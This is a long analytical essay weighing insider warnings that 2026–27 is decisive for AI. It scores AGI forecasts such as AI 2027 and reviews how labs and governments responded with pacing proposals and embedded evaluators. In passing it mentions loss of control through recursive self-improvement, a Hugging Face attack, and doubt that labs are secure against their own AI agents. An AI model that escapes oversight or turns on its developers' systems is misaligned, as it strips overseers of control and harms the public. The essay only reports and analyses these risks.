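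Aschenbrenner's interests are much larger and easier to see. After OpenAI dismissed him, he started an investment fund named after his essay, *Situational Awareness*, and by August 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. He gains if other investors come to share his view of AI, which gives him a reason to promote it. Unlike most forecasters, he also loses money if his bets are wrong. But a bet on chips or electricity can pay off simply because companies build a lot of data centres, even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2040, so a good return would be weak evidence for AGI by 2027.

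People who go to work for a nonprofit aren't financially independent of the labs either. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Alarm about AI may bring these organisations more donations, but a pause in AI development that lowered the labs' share prices could cost them much more. Coxon has promised his OpenAI money to such organisations and plans to work for a nonprofit himself.

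These interests matter more when a claim rests on private conversations or unpublished figures, because the public has only the speaker's word for it. They are not a reason to ignore an argument that readers can check.

### How far Coxon's colleagues support him

A report by one person can still be worth something if it would have been much less likely had the claim been false. Suppose, once more with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that the next year or two is decisive. That is odds of 1 to 9. If a researcher in Coxon's position is three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, then

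(1 to 9) × 3 = 3 to 9, or 25%

This is a large change, but the reader still thinks the claim is probably false. The factor of three is also too high if people at Anthropic arrived expecting crunch time and would have talked about it anyway. With a factor of 1.5, the reader's estimate rises only from 10% to 14%.

A second report with the same factor of three would raise the reader's estimate from 25% to 50%, but only if the second person had reached the view separately. If both people got it from the same colleague, the estimate should stay at 25%. Anthropic's researchers share an office chat, internal data and many friends, so their statements are closer to the second case.

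Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the most important corroboration because he runs the relevant research at Anthropic and still worked there when he wrote it. He confirmed that colleagues share the fear. He also said, with more authority than any outsider could, that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He wrote this shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and it is hard to see how admitting that there is no plan would help sales, even if talk of extinction does, as critics think.

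Hubinger did not confirm the timeline of one to two years. His estimate covers a decade, and although he wrote that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, he gave no date for it. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 2% in the first two years and 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's estimate is higher than 10%. He may also expect most of the risk to come early, but he doesn't say that. He disagreed with Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, writing that he believes the company is trying its best.

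Marks came closer to giving a date. Axios quotes him as saying that human extinction, or something similarly bad, "could happen in the next few years", which is as vague about timing as Coxon's phrase. He was writing in a personal capacity and gave no probability. According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. Marks works on a different part of the problem from Hubinger, so this independently supports Hubinger's remark about the missing plan.

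Axios's reporters had also been talking for months with dozens of people inside the two companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. The reporters thought it would be reckless not to take people who see unreleased models seriously, but conceded that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Their reporting makes it very likely that Coxon described the mood correctly, but hearing about the mood from more employees adds little evidence about whether it is justified.

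A survey would be better evidence than any number of interviews because it can include people who don't want to speak to a journalist. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster as a whole. The higher answer suggests that the wording influenced people a good deal.

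The 10% is not as close to Hubinger's figure as Nolan says, because the survey questions had no deadline, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years. Somebody who gives 10% for all of the future might give 1% for the next decade. The researchers also answered before ChatGPT came out, so the gap could reflect four years of progress rather than anything Hubinger has seen at Anthropic.

The July petition for pacing AI, which had more than 1,300 signatures by Nolan's count, is good evidence that concern extends far beyond the people who resign, but it didn't require signers to say when they expect the danger. Nobody seems to have surveyed both a random sample of lab staff and outside experts, using the same question about when they expect advanced AI. Without such a survey, it is unclear whether working in a lab makes people expect advanced AI sooner, or whether the labs mostly hire people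 who already do.

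## How earlier predictions have turned out so far

Outsiders can also judge insiders by their earlier predictions, but it is too early to check most of them. On 17 September 2024, William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", using OpenAI's definition of AGI (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said that OpenAI's new system, o1, announced a few days earlier, had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal, but that there were still significant gaps to close. The three years end in September 2027.

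The table scores his claim and other dated ones as of December 2026. Kokotajlo's claim comes from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists his past statements. The table includes Elon Musk for comparison. *2025 in AI predictions* marks one of Musk's claims as mostly false, and *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) calls another the most aggressive public claim about AGI.

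| Who | When | Claim | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | By mid-2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo | February 2024 | Within three years is "about when we get to 50% chance of AGI" | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Not yet due; cannot fail |
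| Saunders, interview | 2024 | Colleagues think "we could be 3 years away from something dangerous" | 2027 | Too vague |
| Saunders, Senate | September 2024 | AGI "plausible" in "as little as three years" | September 2027 | Not yet due; cannot fail |
| Campbell | Late 2024 | "Vastly more powerful systems we think could arrive this decade" | End of the decade | Too vague |
| Ba | February 2026 | Self-improvement loops will probably start within twelve months | February 2027 | Not yet due; already met on the loosest definition |
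| Clark | 2026 | At least 60% that an AI model fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Benton | September 2026 | AI agents may surpass every living human "within the next couple of years" | About September 2028 | Not yet due; cannot fail |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Things could already be "out of control" | End of 2027 | Not yet due; cannot fail |
| Coxon, on AI's builders | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | End of 2029 or 2030 | Not yet due; cannot fail |
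| Coxon, on colleagues | September 2026 | The next year or two is "crunch time for humanity" | September 2028 | Too vague |

Of the ten claims by people who left a lab, seven aren't due yet and three are too vague to score. Seven of the ten also use "could", "may" or "plausible", so they could come true but wouldn't be proved wrong if the predicted event didn't happen. If Saunders meant a 10% chance of AGI by September 2027, he would expect it not to arrive by then. If it did, he would deserve some credit, because many people would have put the chance at 1%.

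Kokotajlo's 50% is a proper forecast, but a single outcome will be only weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who gave AGI a 50% chance by some date and one who gave it 5%. If the date passes without AGI, the odds between them become 50 to 95, so the reader should still give the first forecaster about a 34% chance of having had the better estimate. A longer record of smaller predictions is better evidence of a forecaster's skill, and Kokotajlo has the best-documented one.

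### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote what he thought would happen in 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that had happened, and so on. He said he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

Much of the technical forecast was good. Kokotajlo expected that companies would turn large models into chatbots that people would pay for, and that the hype would become "insane" in 2023. For 2025 he predicted that developers would lose interest in making models bigger and would have them run for longer before answering, which is roughly what reasoning models do. For 2026 he predicted AI assistants that finally do valuable work, a stock market excited about them, and no visible acceleration in GDP. American GDP growth was indeed average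 in the spring of 2026. The assistants also found paying customers. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't materialise.

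Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda is bigger than its place in a short list suggests, because propaganda takes up a large part of his story. He predicted that by 2026 the internet would be split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, and that conservative Christians would use their own email program and payment system. He also expected the hype to fade in 2024. He predicted the technology much better than people's response to it, and the idea of crunch time depends on both.

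*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades all 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly results add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 (44%) for 2024. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Getting 44% fully right three years ahead is impressive if the predictions were surprising in 2021, but much less so if informed people already expected most of them. The right comparison would be with an equally detailed forecast from 2021, and Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce one that had done better.

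The story stops in 2026, before any AI in it becomes superintelligent. Its accuracy is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo about the next few years of products and training methods, but he made no prediction in it about an intelligence explosion. When he wrote it, his median date for AGI was about 2029, so it is too early to score that forecast.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is much easier to score because it contains many numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form the calculation is

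pace = change that happened / change predicted

For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives 2.5 / 13, or about 0.19 of the predicted pace.

Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they reported roughly 65%. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Although they were assessing their own work, they chose the method that gave lower figures.

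AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph. The graph contained an error, so which score is fair depends on whether one is grading the model or the published forecast. The forecasters rated most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 as on pace, including personal assistants that impressed people in demonstrations but struggled to find users. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most.

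The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a co-author said this mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting point. The story came out before METR released its trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. According to the AI Futures Project, the estimate for early 2025 was therefore too high, and the speed-up only reached that level late in the year.

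By August the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the rise may come from the AI Futures Project removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the test. The team called the story's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss". In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The leading lab in the story is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but the team doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic was secure even against its own AI agents.

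Lifland and colleagues' largest numerical error was to expect more public attention to AI than a survey found. They wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. In the comments on their update, a reader answered that the survey deserved more trust than their impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it. Forecasters who grade their own predictions risk making this kind of mistake. Another objection in the comments would have improved their score by removing the question, on the grounds that public attention doesn't speed up AI progress and arguably doesn't belong in a test of timelines.

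A pace can be turned into a date. The story reaches fully automated coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after its publication in April 2025, so

date of automated coding = April 2025 + 21 months / pace

That gives December 2027 at 65%, August 2027 at 75% and March 2027 at 90%. The choice of grading method shifts the date by less than a year. Whether events are following the scenario at all matters far more, because the formula assumes that every step will happen and that only the speed is uncertain.

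The measure of AI's effect on research also had the worst score in February but was five months ahead of schedule in November, when the team adopted METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI probably did speed up research a good deal in those nine months, but a measure that swings so far has a lot of error.

People outside the team got broadly similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, with 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. It also reported that some risks had come early. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software security flaws about a year before a model in the story does. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that models missed an August 2025 computer-use target by a month and three percentage points, and that an agent built on GPT-5 beat the target a few days later.

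Aschenbrenner's essay has done about as well on a shorter list of predictions. The two-year scorecard rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open (including AGI by 2027) and two as too early to grade. He was right that spending on data centres would rise sharply, but wrong that freely downloadable models would fade, since in mid-2026 these were only three to six months behind the best. The person who maintains the scorecard used Claude for much of the research, and Claude also did most of the analysis in *How did Leo do?* (2026), so neither assessment is entirely an independent human judgement.

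### Whether the date keeps receding

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted doomsday. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. The objection is correct, since 2027 was the mode when *AI 2027* came out, while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. But the year in the title made the mistake easy to make. Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but the story's dates had stayed the same.

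The table shows their median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The April 2026 dates are their previous medians minus a year and a half, which is how far they said their medians had moved.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Years left for Kokotajlo | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3.5 | 2038 |
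| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | 3 | Mid-2033 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was the same date as in 2021. That date had been about eight years away in 2021 and was now about three years away. But between January 2025 and January 2026, his forecast moved about three and a half years later, and someone who had followed him only during that period could reasonably have suspected that the date would never arrive.

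A predicted date can keep receding even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Someone who thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median about five years away. Kokotajlo can't use that defence, because he extrapolates trends that are supposed to bring AGI closer. If his median were still three years away in 2029, that would be strong evidence against his method.

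By a stricter test, a forecaster who updates well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to a later date next month should move now. Kokotajlo's date moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times since. If the direction of each move were a coin toss, eleven moves would form three or fewer runs (unbroken series in one direction) only about 5% of the time. This suggests that he may react to news too gradually, though some of the moves were tiny and eleven is a small number.

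In February 2025 he moved his forecast later because an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work had convinced him, and he suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to it. In 2026 he moved it earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. Both changes were reasonable responses to evidence, but a forecast that can move three years in one direction and most of the way back within two years is too imprecise for anyone to plan around a particular year.

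In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted short timelines, reasoning that people who go into AI safety tend to believe in them. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, one of them in mathematics. His median came 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025. This is weaker support for Kokotajlo than it seems, because Lifland says he has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, other than that it was partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines, the influence he had once tried to correct for.

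Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have not moved any closer since. In August a reader pointed out that the gap remained even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The two men see the same evidence and use the same model, so their disagreement must come mostly from judgements that the evidence hasn't yet settled.

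### The slower forecasters

People who expected slower progress have made large mistakes too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast based on how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. According to Alexander's later assessment, quoted in a comment on the grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo, her estimates of company spending and computing prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes about 4 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of an older, easier task, and had said she was least sure of this number.

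Expert surveys have also moved towards shorter timelines. AI Impacts' 50% date for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042 between its last two surveys, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that its own median expert still underestimates the pace of progress. According to the two-year scorecard, expert medians for AGI fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. That exaggerates the shift, because the 2033 figure is from Metaculus in February 2026, where about 2,000 forecasters answer a different question from the one in surveys of AI researchers. The earlier dates show that many forecasters who expected slower progress were surprised, but they don't prove the old dates wrong, since AGI hasn't arrived.

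Recent forecasts with a deadline are a fairer test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons was clearly too low. Another prediction was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By August, the author thought AI might have disproved that too, but the case turned out to be ambiguous.

Some of the slower forecasts may still prove right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that Anthropic's forecast would be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027. It also predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer at the company a full day. METR's time horizons put models past the full-day mark in 2026. But OpenAI's agents were still failing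 at most research tasks of that length in October, so the moderate forecast looked slightly too optimistic there.

Sceptics also use words that make their predictions hard to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". One reader might cite the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence that both predictions have already failed. Another could reply that nobody died, that people still direct the research, and that the predictions were deliberately qualified with "particularly" and "meaningfully".

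The clearest failures are among short-timeline predictions, because some of these were bold claims with early deadlines. Besides Musk's, *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, by which he meant a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, by the end of that year. Neither prediction came true. One failed 60% forecast is unremarkable, but Taelin's offer suggests he was quite confident.

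### Why good benchmark forecasts don't settle the date

The best collection of resolved forecasts is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Around the end of 2024, it asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. Most respondents had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

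| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
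| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters expected fast progress, and progress was fast. They were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the OpenAI figure they started from was four months old. A more recent figure would have been $6.4 billion, but tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. Revenue is the best evidence here against the complaint that AI gets better at tests without becoming more useful, since customers were paying nearly five times as much by the end of the year.

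Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than those who expected such machines later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. If both groups forecast the benchmarks equally well, their success gives a reader almost no reason to prefer one group's date for AGI.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil expects a longer wait than Lifland mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing all human work, so he could predict every score in the table correctly without changing his mind.

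RE-Bench shows how wide the gap between benchmarks and real research can be. It has seven problems, such as making a piece of code for AI chips run faster, and a program scores each attempt, so an AI can see its score and try again. A researcher at a lab works with millions of lines of code, has several projects going at once, and often gets no clear score. The best model had passed human experts on this benchmark by the end of 2025, but nearly a year later OpenAI's pretraining researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas.

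Predicting a date for superintelligence also requires assuming that skill at measured tasks turns into skill at research, that automated research speeds itself up, and that a shortage of chips doesn't stop it. None of these forecasts tested those assumptions. In *AI 2027* all of that happens during 2027, so a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would still leave the most important part of the scenario untested. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

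## What lab staff, companies and governments did in response

Lab staff, companies and governments had to decide what to do about a possible 2027 deadline before anyone could know whether it was real. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi wrote that a plan is bad if it either needs more time than 2027 allows or counts on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

### Leaving, moving or staying

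Coxon left to avoid contributing to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In September he appealed mainly to other lab researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions". By November he was calling AI a political problem and was no longer sure he had been right to leave. NDTV reports that he told the Stanford audience he was confused about the whole situation.

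One resignation has almost no direct effect on the speed of AI development, because Anthropic has thousands of employees and can hire another pretraining researcher. Leaving can still help through what the person says afterwards or the employer's fear that others will follow. Coxon's remark about "lip service" implies that labs do fear this. If they talk about slowing down because they want to prevent a mass exodus, employees who might leave have some power over them, although by his account labs have so far done no more than talk about it.

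Benton chose a job at METR and gave his reason in the title of his essay, "to hold AI companies accountable". One more researcher makes a bigger difference at an evaluator than at a lab. The few METR staff who investigated Anthropic led several leading forecasters to change their predicted dates. But evaluators depend on companies for access, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report.

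Hubinger stayed to work on the problem that he says his company has no plan to solve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader argument for working inside a lab, which is that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, researchers can influence the industry through their choice of employer, without resigning.

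Money also affects whether staff stay or leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) gives an estimate that nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each when the company went public. That much money makes it easier to believe that staying is right, but it also means hundreds of people can afford to leave.

### Would people who believed it act differently?

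In his newsletter of 19 November, Zvi summarized a common objection: "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." By this reasoning, someone who really expected the decisive moment in 2027 would drop everything else. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, which is compatible with the long weekend in Las Vegas he announced at the start of the same issue.

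The words "fully believed" matter a great deal, because most of these people give 2027 a probability well short of certainty. Suppose a safety researcher can choose between a one-year project worth 1 unit of benefit and a five-year project worth 3. The long project is useless if the decisive moment comes in 2027, which has probability p. Its expected value is therefore

3 × (1 − p)

and it is the better choice whenever p is below two-thirds. Someone who shares Christiano's one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year should start the five-year project, even though an observer might take that as proof that they don't believe their own warning. At 80% they should choose the short project. The objection has force only against people who claim near-certainty about 2027 and still make plans that would take until 2032.

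This criticism is stronger against a company, which can change the pace of AI much more than one employee can. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies to promote AI safety, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its warnings. Zvi reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It also includes a leaked draft bill that would have overridden much of state AI law.

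Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Its filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better, including the draft bill. He described the spending on computing and research as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing.

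Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of its commercial interests, though Zvi thinks other considerations forced it to act in several of those cases. The examples don't address the complaint about research spending. Filters and delayed releases make a model safer for the public, but spending on automated research brings self-improvement closer, whether that spending began before or after Amodei asked for a slower pace.

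Amodei defends his strategy by arguing that Anthropic has to be near the front. In what he calls a "race to the top", other companies copy the safety practices of a successful competitor, and they copy the leader most. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote, and that even the best current practices are far from adequate. The strategy is consistent if careful work by the leader can make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes that it can and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but this is less reassuring because the company has not said what evidence would change its mind.

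### Why Coxon's thread spread

Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic got about 1 million views in its first 48 hours in February 2026. Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to growing public anger about data centres. Hinton left Google before data centres were a political issue, and several polls found that opposition to them became the majority view only in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

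This explains why many people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies, but not the hundredfold increase over Sharma, who posted just as opinion was turning. People who worry about their electricity bills also don't necessarily expect superintelligence in 2027. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and that a senior colleague at Anthropic quickly agreed with Coxon. Coxon's message was also much simpler than Sharma's, and he began giving interviews the day he posted it.

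Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, the information cascade. Suppose each person can see what earlier people said and has a private opinion that is right two times out of three. If the first two people endorse a claim, a third who privately doubts it is outvoted two to one and should endorse it too. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so the thousandth endorsement adds almost no evidence. Cascades can start from false claims as easily as from true ones. Coxon's view count is therefore very little evidence of whether he is right, and because one person can view a post several times, it doesn't show how many people he reached either.

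Critics complained that he had frightened people without telling them what to do. Forlini pointed out that he named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law to pass. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted it would lead to terrible policy. Forlini was milder and thought that a warning without details might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

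The criticism was fair when she published it, two days after the thread. It is out of date now that Coxon has asked for a pause in 2027, and his confidentiality agreement bars him from sharing some of the evidence his critics wanted. But he could have asked for a pause in the original thread without revealing anything confidential, and far more people read the thread than his later remarks.

### What came before the resignation and what came after

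Several of the best-known calls for a slower pace came before Coxon's thread or have only a loose connection with it.

| When in 2026 | What happened | Connection with Coxon's thread |
|---|---|---|
| July | Over 1,100 lab staff asked the US government to support pacing | None; it came first |
| 6 September | Pachocki wrote that labs could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | None; it came first |
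| 8 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could not pause | Same day; no sign that it was a reply |
| By 10 September | US and British politicians called for action | Direct reaction |
| 12 September | Amodei published his first essay on pacing; Altman and Musk responded favourably | Possible, but he had asked for stronger regulation in June |
| Mid-September | Trump rejected guardrails on AI | Unclear |
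| Late September | US–China incident hotline; White House accord | Indirect at most |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposed common limits; Alexandr Wang of Meta warned about the coming year | No clear link |
| 30 November | Amodei published his second essay | Indirect at most |

The July signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so calls for pacing already had senior support at both companies. Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind*, said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The July security incidents had increased pressure on the companies and governments before Coxon resigned.

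The thread most clearly affected politicians. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models that are out of control. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, so the thread may have helped it but did not cause it.

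Amodei published his first essay four days after the thread. In it, he proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He had made a related case in June, when he asked for government powers to block the release of dangerous models, so the thread is unlikely to have given him the idea, though it may have affected when he published.

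Altman agreed with Amodei that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. By mid-November, OpenAI had arranged for what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded evaluators", though evaluators inspect a company's work and don't slow it.

The Trump administration took the opposite view. Bessent said on the day of Coxon's thread that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Less than a week later, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, Axios reported. His government then set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September he and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Neither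 the hotline nor the accord limits how fast anyone develops AI.

Companies have also opposed rules similar to the ones they praise. The New York legislator Alex Bores said that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry and points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps everyone in their current position benefits the leader most. That is a good reason for governments to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is safe.

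Competition law is another reason to involve governments. If rival companies agree to hold back their products, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever their motive. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise labs on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, and treat Amodei's first essay as the start of a new phase in the debate.

The November statements made stronger claims about timing but proposed few measures. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that on 22 November Pachocki proposed that labs agree to limit development according to how well their researchers can understand and supervise their models. Hours later Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence division, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. TheWrap's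 *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his argument that people could hardly control unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

Wang's statement is close to Coxon's idea of a decisive year, and he was still running a frontier lab when he made it. But he named no specific change he wanted, and critics had made the same complaint about Coxon. When users on X asked about his own part in the race, he replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all labs to use the vast majority of their computing to serve customers rather than to improve their models recursively. A lab could do this and still spend the rest of its computing on self-improvement.

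### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei made the most detailed proposal of the autumn in his second essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

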